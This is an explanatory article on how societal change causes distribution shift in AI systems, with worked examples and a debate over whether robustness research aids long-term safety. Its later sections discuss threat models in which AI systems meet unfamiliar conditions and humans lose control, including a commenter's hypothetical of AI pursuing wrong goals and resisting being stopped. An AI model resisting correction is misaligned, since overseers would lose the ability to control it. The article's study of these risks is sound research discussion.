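# Robustness of AI systems to distribution shift from societal change

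## How a changing society changes what AI systems receive

Most AI systems now in use learn from examples. In training, developers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit records of the past, such as loan files, hospital admissions or text from the web. In deployment, people apply the trained model to new cases, such as this month's loan applicants or tonight's patients. A system is robust if it still performs well when the conditions of deployment differ from those of training. They often do differ, because society changes after developers collect their data.

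Ordinary testing can miss the problem. Developers usually train a model on part of their data and score it on the rest. The score is a good guide to later performance if old and new cases are independent draws from one unchanging source. But the test cases come from the same years as the training cases, and *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) notes that a model can do well on them and still fail on inputs from later years.

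Developers of large language models, which learn from vast collections of text and generate text in reply, usually publish a training cutoff, the date after which the training data contains nothing or almost nothing. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026, so the model's newest training data was more than four months old at release. OpenAI's *Compare models* page lists a cutoff of 18 May 2026 for the company's most capable model, so by early December its training data was more than half a year out of date. The gap grows until the next release because developers rarely make major changes to a model's weights in between. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) explains that further training of a large model can be impractical and can damage what the model learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic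 forgetting.

A model's knowledge also doesn't end sharply at its declared cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the dates at which the answers became abruptly worse. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025 with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 points out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then to December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Its knowledge had declined almost two years before the declared cutoff. Models sometimes also have information from after their cutoff. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, and the date does not guarantee that the model has no access to later information.

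Some remedies do not change the model's weights. OpenAI recommends using search tools to find information from after the model's training cutoff. Developers can also add recent events to a model's standing instructions. For example, the programmer Simon Willison reproduced a passage from the instructions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that covers export controls imposed after the model's cutoff. Both remedies depend on a person or the model recognizing that the answer to a question may depend on the date.

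### Distribution shift and its kinds

Let X stand for what a system receives (an applicant's file, a chest scan, a question) and Y for the correct answer. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each pairing of input and answer occurs. Distribution shift means that this pattern differs between training and use:

P_train(X,Y) ≠ P_use(X,Y)

Training finds weights that make the average error small under P_train. As Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, this does not ensure that the error is small under P_use. When records span many years, P_train also does not match any single year. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, write P_train as a weighted sum of the distributions of successive periods, so a model trained on ten years of hospital records learns a mixture of the medical practices from those years.

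To sort the shifts, researchers split the joint distribution into factors. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students have learned, gives the standard identity:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input, and P(X|Y) is the probability of each input given the answer. Each kind of shift is a change in one of these factors.

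Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the correct answer to each input stays the same: P_train(X) ≠ P_use(X), but P_train(Y|X) = P_use(Y|X). For example, as a town ages, its hospital admits more people in their eighties, but illness at that age looks the same as before. A model used there can still become less accurate because its training data included few such patients. Inputs unlike anything in the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

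Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same: P_train(Y) ≠ P_use(Y), but P_train(X|Y) = P_use(X|Y). Liu and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia classifier that developers train when the disease is rare and doctors use when it is common. As an invented illustration, suppose a certain shadow appears on the scans of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. If 2% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has it with probability 14%. If 20% do, the probability is 67%. A model still calibrated to the 2% rate would give 14% in both cases, and sick people would be sent home. In open-set label shift, an extreme version, the correct answer did not exist in training: P_train(Y=y) = 0 and P_use(Y=y) > 0. For example, a system built in 2018 to choose the cause of a lung infection from a fixed list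 had no entry for COVID-19.

Concept drift is a change in the correct answer to the same input, written P_train(Y|X) ≠ P_use(Y|X). Yao and colleagues give the example of the phrase "neural network attack", which once appeared mainly in computer security papers and later became more common in machine learning papers. A program that classifies papers by title then has to label the same phrase differently. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common each class is, calls concept drift the hardest kind of shift for any learning system. If the link between input and answer can change in any way, old data contains no information about the new link, so better original training can't replace newly labelled examples.

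The strict definitions require one factor to stay fixed while another changes, but Holzinger and Colletti observe that the kinds of drift usually occur together. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) argues for looser definitions so that people can describe one episode as containing several kinds. Researchers now use the same terms for large general-purpose models, as in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), but the terms fit these models less well. For a chatbot, X is a whole conversation and Y is any of many acceptable replies, so it can be hard to tell whether "the correct answer" has changed.

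### How social change reaches the inputs

The formulas leave out what happened in the world, and that largely decides how soon anyone notices.

A sudden shock can cause several changes at once. In the COVID-19 pandemic, a new disease appeared, different people came to hospital, and a fever with a cough began to suggest a different illness. Everyone knew about the pandemic, but a model gives no sign of trouble by itself. In their paper on *dashi*, a software library for detecting shifts in health data, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) warn of "silent failures", in which a system keeps making predictions without any warning after the assumptions behind them have broken down.

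Slow drift has no particular date that would prompt anyone to check for it. The standard example is a collection of 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which researchers use to train models to tell male from female students. Hairstyles and clothes change gradually, so a haircut that clearly distinguished the two in one decade is weak evidence a few decades later. In a more practical example, models that forecast electricity demand from the hour, temperature and humidity become less accurate as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads, according to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). A household with rooftop solar panels draws less from the grid on a hot afternoon than it did without them, which is concept drift. Yao and colleagues cite a model that estimated flu from internet searches, which did remarkably well in 2008 but predicted double the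 true incidence in 2013.

When rules change, by contrast, the exact date and the new correct answer are documented. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts, which changed the correct form of every postal address. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 language models and found knowledge of the reform in at least 20. Yet 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in response to at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Adding a date to the question led models to give the new answer, in the best case every time. A training cutoff later than the change therefore does not guarantee up-to-date answers, presumably because far more of the training text uses the old divisions than the new ones.

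A rule adopted after the cutoff leaves no such trace for the model to recover. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in factory workers called for action. The European Union had made that figure its limit in February 2024, some months after the model's probable cutoff. The model applied older, less strict American thresholds, with no hint that they might be out of date.

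Sometimes a system's users change while society as a whole hardly does. *Characterizing Concept Drift* describes a business that uses social and economic factors to make predictions about its customers, and whose mix of customers gradually changes. Success can cause this kind of shift. For example, a writing assistant that its developers tested on office workers may become most popular with schoolchildren.

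AI systems also cause some of the change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) separates shifts that would have happened anyway, such as an ageing population, from those caused by a model's own deployment. A hospital triage system may change which patients arrive and when. If a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank may charge more interest, and the higher payments can then cause the predicted default. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts.

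### A worked example

An invented lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay. The model is right about 95% of applicants with salaried jobs and 80% of those who live from gig work, that is, from short jobs found through apps. Gig workers were scarcer in the training data and their incomes are harder to read. When the lender introduces the model, 80% of applicants are salaried and 20% do gig work, so the model is right

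0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 92% of the time.

Over some years gig work spreads until the applicants divide evenly. Within each group nothing has changed: the same file still implies the same chance of repayment, and the model is as good on each group as it ever was. This is covariate shift, and accuracy falls to

0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 80% = 87.5%.

Then a new law guarantees gig workers a minimum income. Many whose files once pointed to default now repay, but the model still predicts default, and its accuracy on gig workers drops to 60%. This is concept drift, and the total becomes

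0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 60% = 77.5%.

The two changes make each other worse. If the law had come while gig workers were still a fifth of applicants, accuracy would have fallen 4 points, from 92% to 88%. The change in the mix alone would have lowered it by 4.5 points. Together they lower it by 14.5 points, more than the sum of their separate effects, because the drift affects gig workers, whose share has grown.

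The two changes also need different corrections. When only the mix has changed, the old files are still correct but come in the wrong proportions. Liu and colleagues describe a standard correction, importance reweighting, which multiplies each training example's error by the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training. Here each gig worker's file would count 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 times and each salaried worker's file 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 times. After the new law, the same correction does harm because it gives extra weight to the files whose answers are out of date.

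The more damaging change is also harder to detect. The lender can count gig workers on the day they apply. Fernández-Narro and colleagues measure such shifts with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The move from 80/20 to 50/50 is a distance of about 0.27. The new law does more than twice the damage, but it doesn't change the mix of job types, so it adds nothing to that distance. Its effect appears only in repayments, months or years later, and only in part, because the lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

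A fault in the data pipeline can also set off an alarm when society has not changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that such a fault can produce the same shift in the inputs as a real change in the population. If somebody redesigns the application form and the software starts to file part-time employees under gig work, the lender will see a boom in gig work that never happened, and the remedy is to fix the form.

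### Two different questions

Writing on this subject often confuses the question of whether an AI system keeps working as society changes with the question of whether society stays safe while its AI systems receive changing inputs.

The lender shows that the question about the system and the question about society can have different answers. At 77.5% its model is failing and harms the people it wrongly refuses, but the lender can go back to human loan officers with no noticeable effect on the economy. Suppose instead that the model has lost no accuracy and that every bank in the country uses a copy. A recession begins, each copy correctly predicts more defaults, and all the banks stop lending in the same week, which deepens the recession. Researchers can answer the question about the system with test scores from later years. The answer to the question about society also depends on how many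 institutions rely on the same system, what they allow it to decide, and how quickly they could manage without it.

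## The view that robustness research adds little to long-term safety

Research that keeps AI systems accurate as society changes may do very little to keep society safe. Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for this view in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He posted it on the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want. Several researchers disagreed in the comments.

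Critch uses "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are at least as morally serious as human extinction. He distinguishes this from AI safety in general, which also covers problems such as self-driving car crashes. A method that halves the errors of a hospital's triage model improves AI safety but may not change the risk of extinction. A low rating for existential safety therefore doesn't imply that robustness research has little value for the hospital's patients.

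### Critch's ratings and reasons

Critch rated ten areas of research on their helpfulness to existential safety, educational value and neglect, and he calls the scores entirely subjective. Helpfulness depends on what people are likely to do with an area's results, including people with no interest in safety. Educational value is what a researcher worried about extinction would gain from studying the area. Neglect is how far technical progress in the area falls short of what Critch thinks necessary, regardless of how much people talk about it.

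Critch gave out-of-distribution robustness 1/10 for helpfulness. Only preference learning, which studies how AI systems can learn what people want, scored as low. The highest score was 8/10, shared by accountability in machine learning and interpretability, which studies how a model reaches its outputs. Robustness scored higher on educational value, at 4/10. Critch rated its neglect at 5/10 for 2015 and 3/10 for 2020, and expected it to fall to 1/10 by 2030.

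Critch's main worry about progress in robustness is that companies will mostly use it to deploy more AI technology, and sooner. He explains why speed is a problem when discussing alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what a person or institution wants. Better alignment, he argues, brings powerful systems into use earlier and so leaves less time for international treaties on how people may use them. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) later argued more generally that no field of technical research is sure to help humanity regardless of how others apply it, and he named alignment as an example.

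Critch also writes that robustness researchers seldom reflect at length on the structure of society or on human values, and that this leaves the field collectively blind to the consequences of the technologies it helps to build. He sorts his ten areas by the simplest social situation in which each applies, and robustness falls in the simplest group, with one AI system and no people. For example, a researcher can spend years studying how a classifier handles unfamiliar photographs without asking who will use the classifier, or on whom. The closest Critch found to an exception was a 2018 paper by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on robust AI and robust human organizations, which other papers had cited only eight times.

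Paul Christiano, a co-author of an early paper on training AI systems from human preferences, replied in the comments on Critch's post. He called the charge of blindness plausible but asked which bad consequences Critch had in mind. He also doubted that it counted against the research itself. In his view, it might be a reason for a newcomer to spend less time among such researchers, but a method works just as well for people who think about society even if its inventors never did.

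According to Critch, robustness to changing environments has never been particularly neglected in the history of automation, because companies have strong, short-sighted commercial incentives to pursue it. A technology company can't roll out a product that fails as soon as conditions change. He thought robustness had been somewhat neglected in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, but less so in 2020 than in 2015, partly because AI safety had become a more popular subject.

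The claim about money and the claim about speed support different conclusions. If companies already fund plenty of robustness research, one more researcher makes little difference to how robust systems become, though a breakthrough might still help. If companies release a system as soon as it is reliable enough, even a breakthrough changes little except the release date. The second claim is stronger, and Christiano argued for it directly.

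### When companies release a system

Christiano wrote that Critch seemed to assume companies release a technology once its reliability reaches a fixed level. In that case, research would change the release date but have little or no effect on the reliability of what the public gets. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a system when the sum of its reliability and speed reaches a threshold. Better robustness methods would then give the public systems that are more reliable and somewhat slower.

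To illustrate Critch's model with invented numbers, suppose a company releases its system when reliability reaches 60 on some scale. Reliability starts at 40 and gains 5 points a year, so the company releases the system in year 4. If robustness research adds 10 points at the start, reliability begins at 50 and reaches 60 in year 2. The public gets the system two years earlier, with the same reliability of 60.

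Suppose the company in Christiano's model releases its system when reliability plus speed reaches 100. Reliability stays at 40, while speed starts at 40 and gains 5 points a year. The sum reaches 100 in year 4, when speed is 60. If research raises reliability to 50, the sum reaches 100 in year 2, when speed is 50. Release again comes two years earlier, but this time the system's reliability is 50 instead of 40.

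In both examples, robustness research speeds up deployment by two years, so the two men can agree on that point. They disagree about whether the public gets a more reliable system in return for the lost time.

Critch said Christiano's description of his view was more or less right. He thinks reliability so dominates decisions to deploy real technology that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. In his view, slower progress in robustness would delay transformative technology much more than it would improve quality or safety on the day of release. He claimed only that contributions to robustness research have little direct value for humanity's long-term fate, and said he was not telling anyone to fear the research for shortening the time available.

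Most companies presumably fall somewhere between the two models, and a little algebra shows how much that matters. Let reliability R and speed S both gain 5 points a year, and let the company release its system when

wR + (1 − w)S

reaches a threshold, where w is the weight it gives to reliability. Research that adds 10 points of reliability brings release forward by 2w years. Over those 2w years reliability would have risen by 10w points anyway, so the released system is better by 10(1 − w) points. With equal weights (w = 0.5) it comes out one year early and 5 points more reliable. With w = 0.9 it comes out 1.8 years early and only 1 point more reliable. Critch therefore doesn't need reliability to be the only factor, as long as it far outweighs the others. How large w is in practice is a question about real release decisions, and neither man offered any evidence on it in the exchange.

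The argument has a gap where social change is concerned. Before release, a company can only weigh the reliability it can measure on past and present data. Suppose that new research does nothing for this year's test scores but stops a model from losing 10 points over the following three years. Under Critch's rule the company still releases in year 4, because the measured reliability is the same, so the research gives the public a system that stays reliable for longer without hastening its release. Critch could answer that customers notice when a product goes stale, so companies will learn to test for staleness too. That answer is fair for slow, visible decay but poor for a rare failure that no customer has met yet.

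The release threshold may also be too low. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, who co-wrote the longer report behind Critch's ratings with him, describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a better aligned one becomes useful while it is still untrustworthy, which creates a huge incentive to deploy it. Krueger imagines making a billion dollars from a system that has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, and the person deciding to deploy the system would bear almost none of that harm.

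Nisan, a commenter on Critch's post, had a similar doubt. Nisan would believe that alignment research does not help if any product that passed a company's internal review and provoked no immediate lawsuits were aligned enough not to end the world, but did not think alignment was that easy. Krueger and Nisan are both concerned with alignment, but the same reasoning applies to reliability, where it supports two opposing conclusions. If companies release systems at an unsafe level of reliability, research that gets them to that level sooner does harm. But in that case commercial incentives also fail to produce the reliability that existential safety requires, and research on closing that gap is more neglected than Critch's scores imply.

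### A million safe operations

Critch's own post contains a good reason to think better of robustness research. In discussing agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they make decisions, he lists operations that will happen very often in a world full of AI, such as a person handing a task to an AI system, a company deploying a system in a new context, or one AI system building or upgrading another. He then supposes that some outcome, such as human extinction, must never result from any of these operations, and asks how safe each one has to be if there are a million of them. He calls a million a modest number, given the world's population.

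Let p be the confidence that one operation is safe, given that the earlier ones were. If p is the same throughout, the confidence that all million are safe is p multiplied by itself a million times. To be just 55% sure of the whole series therefore requires

p^1,000,000 = 0.55, so p = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994.

That is Critch's figure of about 99.99994%, or a chance of disaster of roughly 1 in 1.7 million per operation. It is an average on a logarithmic scale, so some operations can be riskier if others are safer. At 99.9999% per operation, confidence in the whole series drops to 37%, and at 99.999% to about 1 in 22,000. Krueger's one-in-a-million gamble looks small when one developer takes it once, but a million such gambles would have a 63% chance of ending in catastrophe.

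Some harms, such as pollution or the exhaustion of resources, accumulate instead of striking all at once. For these the sum is simpler: to keep the total below 100 units over a million operations, each may add 0.0001 units on average. (Critch's post gives 0.00001, which is ten times stricter than necessary.)

Nobody can reach this level of confidence just by running a trial and counting successes. If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 per operation, a trial of 1,000 operations would go perfectly about nine times out of ten, and the company would see no reason to hold back. But a million operations would almost certainly include a disaster. This assumes that conditions stay the same. When they change, even a long run of successes is weaker evidence.

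In a note to the calculation, Critch asks how anyone can know that an operation is safe to perform a million times if it was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting, but the setting is changing. He calls this a special case of an out-of-distribution question. He says robustness research has educational value mainly because of this question, and because it helps him think about society itself as something that receives changing inputs.

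Christiano quoted Critch's note in reply and wrote that being able to test a property during training and still rely on it later is "basically the goal" of robustness research. Reaching that goal would answer a question that Critch himself thinks society must answer about a great many operations, so a rating of 1/10 for the field seems hard to justify.

Christiano offered two guesses at what Critch might have in mind. Testing whether a system has a property may be much harder than making the property last, or properties may differ so much that methods for one contribute little to the others. The first guess has some force. A tester can read a chatbot's conversations to see whether it ever passes itself off as human, but hardly knows what to look for when the property is that the chatbot "does not destabilize society". If the tester can't establish that property even on the day of the test,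 a guarantee that today's behaviour will continue is worth little. Christiano thought many people had the opposite intuition, that much of the expected harm comes from behaviour that people would have recognized as a problem during training. If they are right, the difficulty is to make good behaviour last when conditions change, which robustness research addresses directly.

Critch's reply addressed release decisions but not this argument, which weakens his rating more than the one he answered. He does have some grounds for defending the rating. Several of the papers he recommends for their educational value are about detecting images unlike those a network was trained on. Such a method can identify when a classifier's output is doubtful, but not whether deploying the classifier will harm anyone. The field of 2020 was far from addressing the question about a million operations. But this is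 a complaint about which robustness research people do, and Critch largely concedes this when he writes that the area would be more helpful if it paid more attention to the many interacting agents AI systems will operate among.

### Robustness and the demands of regulators

Critch argues that today's technical research can help existential safety mainly by making regulation more feasible. He uses the term "governance demands" for social and political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, certain effects on society, such as demands that AI be fair or that it not lead to human extinction. Such a demand is easier to turn into law once researchers have shown that developers can meet it. Companies can more easily maintain that a demand is impossible when the necessary methods are ten years of research away than when they are one year away.

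Rohin Shah, who was summarising Critch's post for the Alignment Newsletter, thought that robustness research did very well by this standard. He argued that most governance demands will be for properties that people can name in ordinary language but not define precisely, such as fairness. Developers can work out which behaviour has the property and train a system to prefer it, but they still need robustness methods to ensure that the system keeps to it in all situations. Shah expected this combination to work within a decade for some demands, such as that language systems should almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

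Shah's argument holds even if Critch is right about how companies decide. Suppose a regulator wants a reliability of 70 from the company that releases its system at 60. Without the new research, the company reaches 70 in year 6, two years later than it had planned to release, and it will probably fight the rule. With the research, it reaches 70 in year 4, its planned release date. The regulator can therefore turn the whole gain into reliability without delaying the release. In Critch's model, research alone could never do this, but research combined with the regulation he hopes for can. The rating of 1/10 seems to leave this possibility out.

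Koen Holtman, who once worked for a company that made medical equipment, doubted that a lack of research was holding regulation back. Companies that sell such equipment, including diagnostic equipment with AI in it, must document every step of development and quality assurance. A regulator can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Holtman saw no technical obstacle to regulating other powerful AI systems that deal with the public in the same way. He therefore ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch had. His point also weakens Shah's case for robustness, but to a lesser extent. Governments can require paperwork without new methods, but a rule that a system must behave well in all situations is of little use if nobody knows how to comply with it.

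Shah also disagreed with the order of Critch's ranking. He took Critch to believe that incentives for robustness and preference learning are strong enough that people mostly don't need to worry about them, while governance will be much more challenging. Shah rejected at least that comparison, because he was a lot more optimistic than Critch about how ordinary governance would cope with AI. He did agree that incentives would help. He had earlier estimated a 10% risk of existentially bad failures of intent alignment, in which AI systems are not even trying to do what people want, if nobody made a special effort on behalf of the long-term future. He gave strong existing incentives as the main reason the figure was no higher.

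Christiano also suspected that most of Critch's unusual conclusions came from different estimates of the various risks, and said that an argument about the risks' relative size would do most to change his mind. In another reply, Critch assigned the largest share of his probability of existential failure, though not necessarily more than half, to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. He gave no calculation for that estimate, and Shah gave none for the 10% in his comment.

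## The view that unfamiliar conditions are a main route to disaster

Christiano suspected that the dispute over Critch's ratings came down to how large different risks are. Some researchers attribute a large share of the risk to AI systems that behave well in the conditions of their training, then meet conditions their training did not cover and do serious harm before anyone can stop them. If these researchers are right, robustness to a changing society is close to the centre of long-term safety.

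### How distribution shift became a safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists distribution shift among five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. In its running example, a cleaning robot that learned its job on factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or wash an office pet with soap because it has never encountered one. The paper also gives the hypothetical case of an AI system that wrongly but confidently concludes that one region is short of electricity, and so overloads the power grid.

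In these cases the model's confidence is as harmful as its error. The paper therefore calls for models that often perform well on a new distribution and can detect when they don't, so that they can act conservatively or ask a person. A model may be able to estimate that its error is large even when an input is too unfamiliar for it to answer correctly. Safety checks need the same ability. If a robot relies on a learned vision system to confirm that its route is clear, a change in the camera's input can make the check fail without warning. The paper describes small accidents as a very concrete threat and the risk of larger ones as harder to gauge.

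In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set a more ambitious goal of building systems that adapt to evolving environments and endure once-in-a-century events. They point out that even stop signs are hard to handle in every case. A driver must obey one that is tilted or partly hidden, but ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down or that is printed on a shirt. In 2021, models trained on enormous amounts of driving data still failed in such cases. Matching human robustness would not be enough, because groups of people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

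Once-in-a-century events can happen even if society does not change. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, ten years of records will contain no example of it about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). If society is exposed to fifty independent kinds of these events, at least one will happen in about 40% of years (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395). Developers will therefore often train systems on records that contain no example of an event that will soon happen. *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025) gives a related definition of catastrophic failure, in which a strategy looks nearly optimal in a distorted picture of the world, such as one that underrates rare events, but its real value is very different. Longer records and simulations can correct that kind of distortion, but they help much less with an event that has only just become possible.

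Hendrycks and colleagues proposed extreme tests to find where systems break, including some that people would find hard. They suggested simulated environments in which random shocks permanently alter later events, or in which a system's outputs change its own later inputs. They also wanted researchers to study "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant can pay for a flight but books the wrong destination. Because nobody can anticipate everything in training, they asked for systems that keep adapting after release. Such adaptation also lets people feed the systems poisoned data, so the researchers asked for defences against this too.

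*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes a method that adds novelties to AI agents' software environments. Each task keeps its goal and remains solvable, but the agent has to adapt to succeed. The researchers also use the altered tasks for training. These altered environments are still very different from a once-in-a-century event. Tests also go out of date. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who build safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. One interviewee described the recent spread of bad advice about drugs such as Ozempic as a shift in harmful online content. The benchmark builders knew that such shifts make their tests less valid, but this generally did not lead them to keep the tests up to date.

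### Lang's argument from dependence

Leon Lang's *Distribution Shifts and The Importance of AI Safety* (2022), written for readers new to the subject, traces a full path from an unfamiliar situation to a disaster for humanity, which neither *Concrete Problems* nor *Unsolved Problems* does. The disaster is disempowerment, in which humans lose the ability to steer the future of society.

The argument starts with training, in which developers adjust a system until its outputs fit a goal but don't write the goal into the system. The system then behaves as if it cared about the goal, but it may do so only in the conditions of training. For example, a chatbot that learned its manners in one online community may seem rude in another. Lang grants that people can usually notice such a failure, fix the system and try again.

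Lang then supposes that developers build machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (The forecasts Lang cited in 2022 put this or similar milestones between about 2040 and 2059.) People become the slowest part of any business, so companies give AI systems more freedom and more access to important computer systems. A company or country that stopped using them would lose out to rivals that kept using them. AI systems come to do most intellectual work, and people can no longer oversee everything the systems do.

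Innovation speeds up as well, because companies can run many copies of an AI system and use them to improve AI itself. New technology changes the world faster, and the systems, now given more freedom, face situations that never arose in their old, restricted settings. Both changes make conditions less like the training data. Eventually the systems misbehave in ways nobody foresaw, when society can't easily manage without them.

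In the lender example, the job market and the law changed for reasons unrelated to the lender's model. In Lang's story, AI systems cause most of the change themselves. The more useful they are, the sooner their training goes out of date, so good performance today offers little protection against later failure.

The last step, from misbehaviour to disempowerment, needs the most support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that severe disruption and permanent loss are separate claims that need separate arguments. People who hand a great deal of work to AI may still keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Lang's point about competition explains why one company or country would not give up its systems alone, but not why governments could not act together or why people could not repair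 the systems while still using them.

### Correction by trial and error

A commenter on Lang's post raised the second of these doubts. If the problem is an accident caused by distribution shift, people could keep correcting the systems whenever they noticed something going wrong. The commenter thought the argument worked only if AI systems also pursued the wrong goals and so resisted being stopped.

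The post had described training as ending when a system goes into use, but Lang agreed that it need not. If training continues, Lang wrote, the argument also requires either a stronger reason for the shift to end in catastrophe, such as the resistance the commenter described, or the premise that the training signal cannot keep up with the pace of development.

This is a large concession, because if AI systems resist correction, the resistance accounts for most of the danger and the shift only triggers it. Under the premise about pace, the shift remains the main source of danger. As an invented example, suppose that social change creates 10 new situations a year in which a system does harm, and that people need six months to notice and correct each one. About 5 are then uncorrected at any time. If change becomes ten times faster but correction does not, that number rises to about 50. People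 still correct every error within six months, but society's safety depends on how bad the worst of the 50 is and how they combine.

Sienicki and Sienicki qualify this comparison of speeds by noting that even when changes arrive faster than people can respond, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or developers may hold back a release until better controls are ready. However, a correction may not carry over to later conditions. In an artificial model from *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026), retraining on each new year's tasks repaired performance for that year but not for the next.

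Trial and error can also fail when systems do not resist and the world changes slowly, because some errors cannot be undone. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut (2026) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions. One brings a reward of 1 at every later step and the other a reward of 0, and the agent has no way to know beforehand which is which. It can find out only by acting, and by then it cannot change the outcome. Over T steps, an agent that chooses at random falls short of the best possible total by T/2 on average, so the expected loss keeps growing as the agent runs.

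The possibility of an error that society could not repair would be one of Lang's stronger reasons, and it doesn't require a system with goals of its own. But anyone who relies on this reason has to describe such an error, and Lang's post doesn't.

### Why training cannot cover every situation

Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that people can't fully rely on training to prevent errors that they may be unable to correct afterwards. Plaut reasons that developers presumably would not release a system that did serious harm in training, so harm after release is probably due to some difference between conditions in training and conditions after release. One of Plaut's examples is a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian. American investigators found that the collision happened partly because the car could not identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

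Plaut thinks that, in sufficiently general settings, developers can't put every possible situation into the training data. A further reason Plaut gives, which applies directly to social change, is that the world keeps changing, so a system may meet a situation that was not possible when it was trained. With more effort, developers can collect situations they overlooked, but not examples of a law that nobody has passed or a machine that nobody has invented.

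A system's training data may not determine the correct response to such situations. Plaut asks the reader to imagine a robot that learns to make coffee on a work surface with nothing on it but mugs and ingredients. In use, it finds a vase in its way. The training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so a better method of learning from that data would not help.

In the notation for distribution shift, the vase is an input x for which P_train(x) = 0. P_train(Y|x) is then undefined, because the training data contain no correct answers for x. This can be true even if the correct answer has never changed and is obvious to the robot's owner. Importance reweighting helped the lender when only the mix of applicants had changed, but it can't help here because the data contain no vases to reweight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that the method's results become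 very unreliable unless the training and test distributions are close.

The vase is a weaker example for a large language model, because its training text includes a great deal about vases and very little that favours breaking them. Plaut also admits that developers could add vases to the training data. The argument is more convincing where general knowledge is not enough, for example when a new technology raises a question that people have not yet settled. Older text may then contain several analogies that support different answers.

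Plaut also rejects constant human supervision, because there will be too many systems and people react too slowly. A second AI system acting as supervisor might misjudge the same situation. Plaut would instead train systems to recognize unfamiliar situations and then ask for help, or do something safe until help arrives. One person could then supervise many systems.

Plaut and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that asks a mentor for help comes to perform nearly as well as the mentor, even when some errors are irreparable. The rate at which it asks falls towards zero. The agent escapes the "Heaven or Hell" problem because the mentor shows it which action to take. However, the proof requires the agent to measure exactly how closely a new situation resembles earlier ones, which Plaut calls unrealistic. Plaut's experiments with asking for help have had moderate success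 at best. The proof also measures success against the mentor, so if societal change confuses the mentor too, it guarantees only that the agent will do not much worse than the mentor.

### Whether the claim is true by definition

Plaut's opening inference can seem too easy. Conditions after release always differ from training conditions in some way, so any failure can be blamed on the difference.

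Daniel Dewey encountered this objection in the discussion of *My understanding of the alignment problem*. Dewey had warned of "high-level distribution shift", in which the basic workings of a domain stay the same, so that a model remains competent, while the wider situation changes. For example, a model might go on maximizing a company's profit during a national emergency. A commenter whom Dewey addresses as Richard replied that everything in the real world undergoes distribution shift all the time, so the concept doesn't distinguish one situation from another. Richard added that any catastrophe would count as a shift by definition, since the system caused none in training. While admitting that the analogy was unfair, Richard noted that most dangerous human behaviour happens far from where the species evolved, but argued that people are dangerous because of how they think and that their having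 moved explains very little.

Dewey had already described a kind of catastrophe that involves no shift, which he calls "evaluation breakdown". A model may behave harmfully during training in ways that its evaluators fail to recognize, and then continue after release. Because a disaster could have this cause instead, the claim about shift is not true by definition. Richard's complaint that the concept explains little is still reasonable, however. Dewey thinks that the two causes together account for a large part of all possible failures, so a forecast that one or the other will occur rules out very little.

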